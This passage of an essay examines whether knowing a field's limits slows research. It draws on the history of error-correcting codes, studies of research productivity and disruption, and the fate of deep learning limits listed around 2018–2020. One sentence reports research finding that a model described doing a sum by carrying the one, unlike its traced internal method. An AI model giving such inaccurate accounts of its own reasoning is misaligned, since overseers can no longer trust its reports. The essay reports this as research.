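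As Lucky tells it, Weldon was complaining about the researchers' isolation, not the Shannon limit. Mariner's code still used almost five times the minimum power. An experimental code on the Pioneer 9 spacecraft of 1968 had come within about 2 dB of the limit, but only at 512 bits per second and with one error in every 200 bits.

Costello and Forney think that Weldon was really describing algebraic coding, which filled most of the textbooks. They agree that it had reached diminishing returns by 1971. Designers of algebraic codes tried to make any two codewords (valid transmissions) differ in as many bits as possible. This guarantees that the receiver can correct a certain number of errors, but it turned out not to be the way to reach capacity.

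Algebraic decoders also usually rounded every received signal to 0 or 1, which loses 2 to 3 dB. Suppose that a valid message has an even number of 1s, that positive signals stand for 1, and that the receiver measures +0.9, −0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. Rounding gives 1000, which must be wrong, but there is then no way to tell which bit to change. The third signal is by far the weakest, so the best guess is 1010. Other researchers were already using signal strength this way in the 1960s, so algebraic coding had reached a limit of its method rather than the Shannon limit.

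### Why Gallager's codes lay unused

Robert Gallager had invented a much better kind of code at MIT in the early 1960s. His low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes impose many conditions on a long message, each requiring a specific few bits to contain an even number of 1s. The decoder starts with a probability for each bit, based on the received signal. If a condition covers three bits, and two of them are almost certainly 1 and 0, the third is probably 1. The decoder revises the probabilities this way using every condition, then repeats the process. Because each condition covers only a few bits, the work in each round grows in proportion to the length of the message instead of doubling with every extra bit.

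Forney told Guizzo that people had a very good reason to ignore these codes in the 1960s and 1970s, because they were far too complicated for the hardware. Codex, founded in 1962 to sell codes devised by Gallager and James Massey, never seriously considered using these codes. But Costello and Forney admit that it is harder to explain why the neglect lasted until the mid-1990s. In 1981 Michael Tanner extended Gallager's work and pointed out that their decoders would suit the new integrated circuits, but researchers largely forgot his paper too.

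Part of the answer may be that nobody knew how good the codes were. *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (Arıkan, 2015) reports that researchers realised only after rediscovering the codes that they could approach capacity with a feasible amount of computation. Massey also complained that most of his colleagues were studying the "wrong" channel, in which the receiver has already rounded every signal. If so, the field lost decades because it overlooked a solution, rather than because a known limit discouraged researchers.

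### Turbo codes

In 1993 two French engineers, Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, told a conference in Geneva that they had come within about half a decibel of the limit. (The table's 0.7 dB is the distance to a slightly more demanding limit, which allows more than two signal levels.) Many experts did not bother to read the paper, and some said the pair must have made a 3 dB error. Other laboratories soon got the same results. *Turbo Codes for Deep-Space Communications* (Divsalar and Pollara, 1995), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, confirmed the claims and supplied details the original paper had left out.

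A turbo code adds two sets of check bits to the data. The transmitter calculates one set from the data in their original order and the other from the data in scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set. Each decoder estimates how likely every bit is to be a 1, and passes the other decoder the information its own check bits added. After four to ten rounds, their estimates usually agree. As with LDPC codes, the receiver never has to search through all possible messages.

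Berrou and Glavieux were outsiders to coding theory, and Berrou thought this had helped. He told Guizzo a French joke about a simpleton who "didn't know the task was impossible, so he did it". According to Guizzo, some researchers had concluded in the late 1970s that getting close to capacity was hopeless because it would take too much computation.

This gives some support to the strong form of the claim. But the discouraging belief was an unproven guess about computation, and it was wrong. Shannon's theorem implied that better codes existed. Some insiders had also kept trying. In the late 1980s two researchers independently proposed decoding NASA's standard code in repeated rounds, which gained about 1 dB. NASA used the idea to rescue its Galileo mission to Jupiter after the spacecraft's main antenna failed to open.

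The success of turbo codes led researchers with backgrounds in computer science and physics to rediscover LDPC codes. Later designs improved on Gallager's by letting some bits appear in many more conditions than others. The best came within 0.04 dB of the limit in simulations with blocks of ten million bits, and a similar design had a theoretical gap of 0.0045 dB with even longer blocks.

### After the gap closed

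Some researchers kept looking for simpler ways to reach capacity. Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University in Ankara started from an old puzzle about sequential decoding, the method used for Pioneer 9. A sequential decoder follows one possible message bit by bit and backtracks when that message no longer fits the signal. Above a certain transmission rate, called the cutoff rate, the average amount of backtracking becomes unmanageable.

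The cutoff rate is lower than capacity, and it depends on the decoding scheme as well as the channel. Suppose a channel carries two bits at a time and loses half of the pairs. Its capacity is one bit per use and its cutoff rate is 0.68. Arıkan describes a scheme of Massey's in which a separate decoder handles each bit of the pair. The two decoders' cutoff rates add up to 0.83 on the same channel.

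Arıkan's polar codes, published in 2009, use this idea to reach capacity. Suppose a channel loses half its bits. To send two data bits, a and b, the transmitter first sends their exclusive-or and then b. The receiver can recover a only if both transmissions arrive, which happens 25 per cent of the time. Once it has a, it can recover b if either transmission arrives, which happens 75 per cent of the time. The average is still 50 per cent, but b now has a better channel and a has a worse one. Repeating this step with larger groups makes almost every channel nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the transmitter puts data only on the good ones.

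Short messages have a stricter limit than long ones because the share of bits lost varies more from message to message. A channel that loses half of its bits on average will lose about 500 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. To fail only once in 1,000 messages, a code has to allow for about 549 losses, which leaves room for 451 data bits instead of 500. In a message of a million bits, the same precaution reduces the data by only about 0.3 per cent. Long blocks also take time to decode. Early Japanese third-generation phones used turbo codes for pictures and video but kept an older kind of code for speech, because turbo decoding caused too much delay. Fifth-generation networks use polar codes for short control messages and LDPC codes for data.

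On the internet, whole packets of data go missing, and the sender may not know how many. Fountain codes combine pieces of the file to produce as many different packets as the receiver needs to reconstruct it. Compact discs had used algebraic codes since 1980 because these codes cope well with bursts of errors, such as those caused by scratches. By 2006, engineers were considering LDPC codes for storage too.

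Costello and Forney ended their history by asking whether coding theory was finally dead. They thought it had reached diminishing returns on the classical channels, but that work would continue on networks, channels with several users and decoding that needs less computation. They are plainly right about the classical channels if progress is measured by distance from the Shannon limit. A code 0.04 dB from the limit wastes less than 1 per cent of its power, so more research could save very little. The limit itself causes this slowdown, which would have happened even if Shannon had never published it.

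Neither history includes counts of researchers or papers, but Guizzo reported in 2004 that hundreds of groups were working on turbo codes, so activity seems to have grown just as codes were approaching the Shannon limit. Knowing the limit mainly helped people decide what to work on next. Tanner told Guizzo that anybody could now get close to capacity, and that the interesting question was how fast a code ran.

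In 1971, anyone who doubted the claim that coding was dead could calculate how many decibels remained between existing codes and the Shannon limit. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for language models, so we can't check in a similar way whether they have little room left to improve.

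## Studies of slowdown across many fields

Several groups of economists and sociologists have measured slowdown across many fields at once, rather than relying on a few famous episodes. Their clearest finding is that research productivity usually falls while activity grows. But none of them recorded when researchers learned of their field's limits, so the results cannot show whether knowing those limits slowed researchers down.

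### Research productivity and the computer chip

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the average wage of highly educated workers. For example, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year when the wage is $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment.

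Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth rate, roughly 35 per cent a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period the effective number of researchers at the main chip companies and their suppliers grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. The version published in 2020 has the same figure. Counting different types of spending gives factors from 8 to 352, but the highest cover only one or two companies, which were tiny in 1971.

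The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million, so the number added each year also rose about 3-million-fold. The number added each year per effective researcher rose about 165,000-fold from its 1971 level. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

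They found falling productivity almost everywhere else they looked:

| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
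| Deaths from heart disease, counting clinical trials | 1968–2011 | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold |
| The whole American economy | 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |

The decline was not always steady. Productivity in drug research fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered. Productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. About 22 per cent of the 1,712 companies that Bloom and colleagues could follow for two decades became more productive at research. According to the blog Nintil, which mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, the pattern also appears outside the United States.

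Chips had the mildest diminishing returns of the cases for which Bloom and colleagues calculated them. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by only about 13 per cent, while their estimate for the whole economy implies that each doubling of the economy's productivity lowers research productivity by about 90 per cent. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because density doubled more than 20 times, and demand for better chips made the extra research worth paying for. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore poor evidence that a field is about to stall.

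### An industry that published its obstacles

The chip industry also published its unsolved problems. American companies began issuing joint roadmaps in the early 1990s, and these became international at the end of the decade. The roadmaps set targets up to 15 years ahead and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory. Engineers called the point where the red began the "red brick wall". Bloom and colleagues note that people often treated the doubling of transistor counts as a research target.

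The industry got past some of these obstacles at about the time it needed to. By the early 2000s, for example, the insulating layer under a transistor's gate (the part that switches it on and off) was only a few atoms thick and leaked current. Intel began selling chips with a thicker layer of a hafnium-based material in 2007. Other solutions came late. Planners had hoped to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light in the 2000s, but mass production began only around 2019. In the meantime, manufacturers kept their older light source, put water between the lens and the chip, and printed some layers in several passes.

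One obstacle did stop a trend. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that transistors could shrink without making chips hotter if the voltage fell in proportion. A transistor's switching power is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its switching speed. If its dimensions and voltage shrink by 30 per cent, the capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the square of the voltage to 0.49, and the speed can rise to 1.43. Power then falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about 0.49. The area also falls to 0.49, so each square millimetre produces as much heat as before.

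Dennard and colleagues pointed out in the same paper that leakage through a switched-off transistor does not follow this rule. At room temperature, leakage rises about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts cut from the voltage at which a transistor switches. By the mid-2000s designers could no longer reduce the voltage much. At a constant voltage, the same shrinkage leaves the power of each transistor about the same (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1) but fits twice as many into the same area, which doubles the heat. Clock speeds stalled at around 3 or 4 gigahertz. Companies put several processors on each chip instead, and the number of transistors kept growing.

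Clock speeds kept rising for 30 years after the leakage problem was published, and stopped only when the voltage got too low. This timing suggests that the limit itself, rather than knowledge of it, caused the slowdown. The effect of the roadmaps is harder to judge because no similar industry went without one, but they do not seem to have started the decline in research productivity. If research effort rose at a steady rate after 1971, it had already quadrupled by the time the first roadmap appeared.

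### Very large fields

Growth in the number of papers may slow a field's progress. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and compared the order with the following year's. The predicted rank correlation is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000, where 1 would mean that the order never changed.

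In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent received about 17 per cent fewer. Successful new papers in these fields also rose quickly rather than gradually. For papers published in 1980, the predicted median time for a successful paper to enter the top 0.1 per cent was nine years in a small field and less than one year in the largest.

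Chu and Evans think that readers with too many papers to read judge each one by its relation to famous work. Authors then cite the famous work so that readers can see where their own papers fit. Even researchers who joined a field when it was small cited the best-known papers more often as it grew.

Fields usually age as they grow, so the effects of age and size are hard to separate. Chu and Evans report in their supplement that, within a subject and with the year held constant, ten times as many papers raise the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The raw figures imply a rise of about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so size alone seems to explain little more than a third of the relation. They also acknowledge that they cannot directly rule out that a field first finds a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts the papers.

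A field can keep progressing while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. A 1976 paper describing a way to measure protein has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that it would be hard to call the field stagnant.

### How fields rise and fall

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked for a typical life cycle in 1.5 million preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. For each field they calculated the share of all preprints that it produced each year. They then fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers, α for the year of the peak and β for the width:

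share = (1/β) e^(−x) e^(−e^(−x)), where x = (year − α)/β.

This curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields that Singh and colleagues analysed. It rises faster than it falls, so a field that takes four years to go from half its peak share to its peak takes about six years to drop back to half. Early papers had an average of 2 authors, who had typically worked in many other fields, while late papers averaged 4.5 authors with narrower interests. Papers had the most impact before the field reached its peak.

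Singh and colleagues chose the 72 fields from a list of 175, and their selection makes the pattern look more universal than it is. They left out fields with more than one peak, which would exclude a field that declined and revived, as neural networks did. They also left out fields that peaked within three years of the end of the data in 2018, which excludes any field that was still growing.

A field's share of preprints can fall while its output grows. The total number of preprints doubled every six years, so a field that lost half its share in that time still published as many papers as before. Science as a whole has not followed a rise-and-fall curve. The historian Derek de Solla Price predicted that its exponential growth would level off, but Sobkowicz (2026) notes in *Below the Surface* that this has not happened yet.

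### The disruption index

Other researchers have tried to measure what papers contribute instead of how many there are. The disruption index, or CD index, is based on the assumption that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later papers will cite it without citing that earlier work. Each later paper scores +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores. For example, if six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

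Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 25 million papers and 3.5 million patents in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021 preprint; final version in Nature, 2023). They used citations from the first five years. Between 1945 and 2010 the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For patents on computers and communications it fell from 0.30 to 0.06 between 1980 and 2010. Titles also became less varied, and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to ones such as "improve" and "use".

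But the number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 and still publishes 100 groundbreaking ones, their share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

Important papers can have low scores. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, but Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons scores −0.22, because later researchers kept citing the theorems it used. Both papers describe Nobel-winning work. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the measure altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a response to a paper in Science that linked falling disruption to older researchers.

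Park and colleagues argued that a shortage of easy discoveries could not explain the decline, since different fields were unlikely to run out of them at the same time. The same reasoning makes knowledge of limits an unlikely cause, because fields also learn of their limits at different times. But a change in how people cite or how databases record citations would likely cause a simultaneous decline too.

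### Longer reference lists and missing ones

Papers now have longer reference lists, which can lower the index without any change in the research. Suppose each paper that cites a given paper has a 2 per cent chance of also citing any one of its references. If the given paper has 10 references, 18 per cent of the papers citing it will also cite at least one of them. If it has 40, 55 per cent will. If we ignore papers that cite only the references, the index falls from 0.63 to −0.11.

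In 2024, Petersen and colleagues attributed the decline to this "citation inflation", and in 2025 they found little remaining trend between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for it. Wu, Wu and colleagues reply in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) that the steepest decline came before 1995. Park and colleagues had also adjusted for longer reference lists in several ways and still found a decline.

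The other main objection concerns missing data. In the example with ten later papers, suppose the database is missing the original paper's references. The eight papers that cite it now all count as +1, the other two are no longer counted, and the index rises from 0.4 to its maximum of 1. If old records lack references more often than new ones, average disruption will seem to fall.

Vincent Holst and colleagues made this argument in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). They checked 100 papers that their database listed as having no references and found that 93 did have some. Nature published their critique and a reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critique had a more cautious title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, according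 to Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026). The university still claims in *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation* that almost all of the decline disappears after correction.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that the critics had used a poor database. The critics' database contained about three times as many works without references as Park and colleagues' database, including 456 For Dummies guides and 50 Dr. Seuss and Curious George books. Park and colleagues' database included 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked, and had the references for 45 of those 48. When Park and colleagues removed every work without references from the critics' data, average disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

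They also ran the critics' statistical model on their original data and got a fall of 0.082, roughly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner. This fall is statistically clear but only about a fifth of the fall in the raw averages. The model also adjusts for other changes, such as longer reference lists, so missing data cannot account for the whole difference. Disruption, as the index measures it, probably did decline, but much less than the original figures suggested. The two sides still disagree. According to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the critics say they have since reconstructed Park and colleagues' analysis of the original database and that their objection holds, while Funk says they did it improperly.

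Wu and colleagues, among them the three researchers who wrote the disputed paper, list 105 studies and report that the large majority found a decline. The total exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because many of the studies apply similar indices to the same few databases. Wu and colleagues also found the studies by searching for work that cited four articles, two of them by members of their own group. Sobkowicz notes that the list had not been peer reviewed. The most useful studies on the list don't rely on citations. For example, Bowen and colleagues compared the wording of American patents and found that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

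Some studies found exceptions to the slowdown. Fetal surgery became more disruptive between 1975 and 2021, and very disruptive patents became more common after 2008, especially in information technology. An older field can apparently become more disruptive again. *Breakthrough Asymmetries across Disciplines and Countries* (2025) describes a group of subfields, including astronomy and paleontology, in which disruption peaked in the 1960s, gave way to consolidation for two decades and recovered modestly after 2000.

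### Artificial intelligence by the same measures

Several of the studies that Wu and colleagues list are about AI, and their findings differ on the recent trend. Tang and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness of 646,100 AI papers fell continuously from 1950 to 2014, then rose as deep learning took over. But another 2024 study of about 665,000 papers, which measured their text instead of citations, found a decline over the whole period from 1961 to 2023. A 2023 thesis by Van Zutphen also found that AI papers were still becoming less disruptive up to 2020. Cao and Cai reported the same for AI patents over the previous two decades.

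Two other studies suggest possible reasons for the mixed results. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that AI researchers produced less disruptive work after moving from universities to companies, and such moves became more common between 2000 and 2021. A study of economics papers, also on Wu and colleagues' list, found that papers using machine learning were more disruptive than the rest, particularly after 2010. Machine learning may therefore have changed other subjects while its own papers increasingly built on one another.

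These findings are weak evidence about performance. Tang and colleagues' figures show AI becoming less disruptive throughout the decades that produced backpropagation, LSTM and AlexNet. The decline in patents that Cao and Cai found covers the years in which neural networks learned to recognise photographs and translate text. Bloom and colleagues' measure would be more informative, since progress in AI has also become more expensive.

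AI is one of the ten largest fields that Chu and Evans plotted, and their explanation fits it reasonably well. A very large field may concentrate on one successful design because nobody has time to assess the alternatives. This would slow the search for a replacement, but knowing the design's limits would not be the cause. If anything, knowing more about them would give researchers a better reason to look elsewhere.

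### The missing date

These studies relate slowdown to a field's age, its size or the effort that goes into it. Wu and colleagues also list explanations such as larger teams, older researchers, narrower reading and cautious peer reviewers, but they do not mention the discovery of a limit. None of the studies described here identifies when a limit was discovered.

Boot and Vladimirov's 2025 study of American patents is probably the closest to this question. They used a law that took effect in 2000 and made most patent applications public after 18 months. Inventors could then see sooner what their rivals were doing, and the share of patents that were not disruptive rose substantially. Researchers' knowledge changed at a known date, but they learned about other people's inventions, not about a limit.

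A direct test would need three dates for each field: when somebody first published the limit, when most of the field had heard of it, and when performance came close to it. For perceptrons the first two might be 1961 and 1969, and a study that used only the later date would miss the groups that left in between. Researchers would have to choose the limits by a fixed rule, such as taking every impossibility result in a set of review journals, before looking at what happened next. They would then match each field with others of similar age, size and growth in which nobody had published a limit, and compare new entrants, funding and benchmark scores for ten years before and after.

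Suppose the number of researchers in a field grew by 10 per cent a year before the publication and 4 per cent a year afterwards, while growth in the matched fields fell from 10 to 7 per cent. The estimated effect is the field's 6-point drop minus the 3-point drop in the matched fields, or 3 percentage points. If growth had already dropped two years before the publication, the decline may have prompted the paper.

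Even this comparison would not fully separate the effect of a limit from the effect of knowing about it, since both could slow the field at about the same time. Mistaken limits would help, because a limit that does not exist can slow research only if people believe in it. Examples include Buckingham's 1923 calculation about jet engines and the belief among some coding researchers that decoding near capacity would take too much computation. A few dozen such mistakes, each matched with comparable fields, would give a fairly clean estimate of the effect of belief. That estimate might be too low for real limits, since people can discover that a limit is mistaken and resume their research.

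## What became of the limits of deep learning listed in 2018 to 2020

Shortly before language models became large, Gary Marcus published a list of ten limits of deep learning, in January 2018, and Carla Zoe Cremer collected 40 from experts, in 2019 and early 2020. Researchers have since overcome some of these limits and reduced most of the others that can be checked, though a few remain. Papers about the limits of language models multiplied over the following years, and the field kept growing.

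### The lists as forecasts

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that the technique needed too much data, worked poorly when conditions changed, had no natural way to represent clauses inside clauses, and was poor at inferring what a text did not state. He also thought it was opaque, made little use of existing knowledge, could not tell causation from correlation, suited only a stable world, was easy to fool, and was hard to build reliable products with. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares his list to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's survey of AI's failings decades earlier.

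Nine of Marcus's ten headings include the words "thus far", so he was mostly describing the systems of the day. He did predict that deep learning would not lead to human-like general intelligence unless researchers combined it with other techniques, particularly symbolic AI. He did not want anyone to abandon deep learning, but he worried that exaggerated promises would bring another AI winter and that the field would get stuck refining one kind of model.

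Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts for *Deep limitations?* (2021). Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians. She asked, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do. Some of the 40 answers overlap, and she did not try to measure how common each opinion was.

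The experts disagreed about five questions:

- whether neural networks form abstract ideas
- how well they generalise
- whether they can, or must, build causal models that explain the world
- whether planning would emerge from training in complex enough surroundings
- whether they need to learn by intervening in the real world

Optimists thought that more data and computing power might produce reasoning and planning. Pessimists thought that essential ideas were missing.

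In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed using such limits as early warnings. Experts would draw an arrow from each missing ability to the others it would make possible, and governments would watch the abilities with the most arrows. Like Hughes with his reverse salients, they thought the next advance might start at a known obstacle.

The table scores eleven items from the paper and the interviews. "Scale" means more data, larger models and more computing power.

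| Item | What critics said | Later evidence | Verdict | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Deep learning had little to offer | Over 90% on a pronoun test by 2019 | Overcome on this test | Scale |
| Grammar | Networks could not build or analyse sentences properly | Fluent, grammatical text from 2020 | Overcome | Scale |
| Learning from few examples | Needed thousands of examples or more | One definition is enough for a new word, but training takes far more text than a child hears | Reduced | Scale |
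| Cause and effect | No inherent representation of causes | Good on familiar causes, near chance on abstract ones (2023) | Reduced | Scale |
| New combinations of familiar parts | Networks failed badly | One network did about as well as people (2023) | Reduced | New training method |
| Planning | Might never emerge | 98% on a block-stacking test (2024), but failure on very long puzzles (2025) | Reduced | Reinforcement learning |
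| A changing world | Suited only to stable conditions | Behind the best human forecasters (2025) | Reduced | Scale and tools |
| Writing up research | Machines could not write a paper's discussion section | A machine-written paper passed a workshop's peer review (2025) | Reduced | Tools around the model |
| Irrelevant sentences | Accuracy fell by half | A stray remark still more than doubled the risk of error (2025) | Reduced | Scale and reinforcement learning |
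| Slightly altered games | Agents failed | Agents trained on one game still failed (2025) | Standing for such agents | – |
| Transparency | Networks were black boxes | A new method gave useful insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried (2025) | Standing | – |

### What scale solved

Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried using deep learning to answer common-sense questions that people can answer without special training, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son or whether a salad can be made out of a polyester shirt. The best-known test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, uses sentences such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A program has to work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". By 2019 language models were scoring above 90 per cent. Marcus and his frequent co-author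 Ernest Davis helped write a history of the test, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), but they did not accept that machines now had common sense.

Training on text helps because some words are hard to predict without this sort of knowledge. After "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too", "small" is much more likely than "big". A model that captures the fact that an object must be smaller than its container will predict better, even if nobody ever explains this to it.

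Deep learning overcame its limits in grammar even faster. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, within months of Cremer's last interviews, and Marcus himself later called its output fluent and grammatical.

The complaint about data was half right. Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged over 10 and under 21, and noted that people can use it after hearing one definition. He wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions this way. But when OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, it used the word in a sensible sentence. The model's weights did not change, because the definition was part of the text it was continuing.

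The training that made this possible used about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 3,000 times the perhaps 100 million words a child hears by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, or 150,000 times the child's total. Deep learning therefore needs more data than it did when Marcus complained, although users notice this less.

Part of the difficulty of inferring causation applies to any method, not just deep learning. A table showing that tall children know more words would look the same whether height improved vocabulary, vocabulary improved height, or age increased both. No method that learns only from those two columns can tell which is true, and people rely on experiments or other knowledge to decide. The text that language models learn from contains plenty of both. In 2023 GPT-4 picked the right direction of cause in 97 per cent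 of pairs such as altitude and temperature, though its training data probably covered many of them. In another study that year, 17 language models did little better than chance at working out causes from stated correlations between abstract variables.

### What new training methods solved

Some of Marcus's best evidence came from a 2017 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained recurrent networks on commands such as "walk twice" and "jump", then tested them on new combinations such as "jump twice". People find this trivial, but the networks nearly always failed. In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a network that did about as well as people on similar tests. They had trained it on a long series of small tasks in which made-up words kept changing meaning, so it had to learn how to combine meanings rather than memorise them. It still failed on kinds of combination it had not practised.

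Planning improved through reinforcement learning. In a standard test, a program must find the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks. The best ordinary language model in a 2024 comparison solved 63 per cent of these problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 98 per cent. When the testers replaced the usual words with misleading ones but left the logic unchanged, o1-preview solved 53 per cent. A conventional planning program solved all the problems in both versions.

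In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles got long enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs, one at a time, from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs need 255 and 10 need 1,023. Marcus saw the results as strong support for his position. Critics replied that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limit, and that models could write a short program that solved the puzzle for any number of discs.

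The critics had a good point, because even a small risk of error on each move ruins a long solution. A player who gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will solve the puzzle with 8 discs 77 per cent of the time, with 10 discs 36 per cent of the time, and with 15 discs practically never. The collapse need not mean that the player doesn't understand the puzzle, but nobody should rely on such a model for a long job without some way of checking its work.

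### What tools solved

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they hold no information about later events. Marcus had warned that deep learning would do badly in politics and economics, where conditions keep changing. Search tools help by adding recent documents to the model's input. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with people with excellent forecasting records. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The best model scored 0.101 and the people scored 0.081. Models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public.

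Cremer also asked her experts why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference. Software built around language models had produced them from start to finish, including the experiments. Reviewers accepted one, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept far more papers than main conferences do. Sakana also admitted that the software had made some embarrassing citation errors, such as crediting LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

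### What went the critics' way

In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious took an agent trained on the video game Breakout and moved its paddle up slightly, or put a wall in the middle of the screen. The agent failed, which Marcus took as proof that it had never learned what a paddle or a wall was. Quentin Delfosse and colleagues found much the same in 2025, even when they made the games easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after hitting the ball. People cope with this, but agents that had learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball did much worse. Language models are a different kind of system, and their scores on the unfamiliar puzzles and games of the ARC-AGI benchmark have risen steeply.

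Irrelevant text also still causes errors. Marcus cited a 2017 experiment in which one added sentence cut the average accuracy of 16 reading systems from 75 to 36 per cent, raising their error rate from 25 to 64 per cent. In 2025 researchers found that a reasoning model was more than twice as likely to get a maths problem wrong when they added a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The proportional increase is similar, but it adds fewer errors because these models make far fewer mistakes to begin with.

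Nobody can yet tell from a network's weights why it gave a particular answer. In March 2025 Anthropic traced the steps inside one of its models by replacing parts of it with a more readable copy. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer and separately worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Anthropic said its tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

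Marcus was also right that researchers would keep finding ways to fool neural networks. His complaint about engineering is harder to judge, because companies now build many products on deep learning but still cannot guarantee how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

The table probably makes deep learning look better than it is, because it can include only abilities that somebody knows how to test. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* makes a similar objection to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who argued from chess, Go, vision and language that general methods with enough computing power eventually work best. These are mostly tasks with clear right answers. The article contrasts them with car financing, where a team of data scientists struggled even to decide what their model should predict.

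### Extrapolation, or more training data

Most of Marcus's ten complaints stemmed from an experiment he first ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, for example outputting 14 when given 15.

This happens because backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the input that the weight carries. The training numbers were all even, so their last binary digit was always 0, and the weights leading from that digit's input never changed. The correct output for that digit was also always 0, so the network learned to output 0 there, which turns 15 (1111 in binary) into 14 (1110). Adding layers did not help. Using the same weights for every digit would have helped, because whatever the network learned about the other digits would then apply to the last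 one. Convolutional networks share weights in this way across positions in a picture, but Marcus thought there was no general solution.

A modern language model can copy the number 15, but its training data contains a huge number of odd numbers. Marcus could therefore say that developers have avoided the problem by collecting examples of almost everything. A defender of deep learning could answer that the made-up words and rules in Lake and Baroni's tests were new to their network. Both are partly right, and the matter is hard to settle for the largest models because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

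It makes no difference to someone who wants an email translated which side is right, but Marcus's account is still useful for predicting where models will fail. It implies that they will do worst on tasks unlike anything in their training data, which fits the results on both the misleadingly worded block puzzles and the abstract questions about causes.

### The wall of 2022

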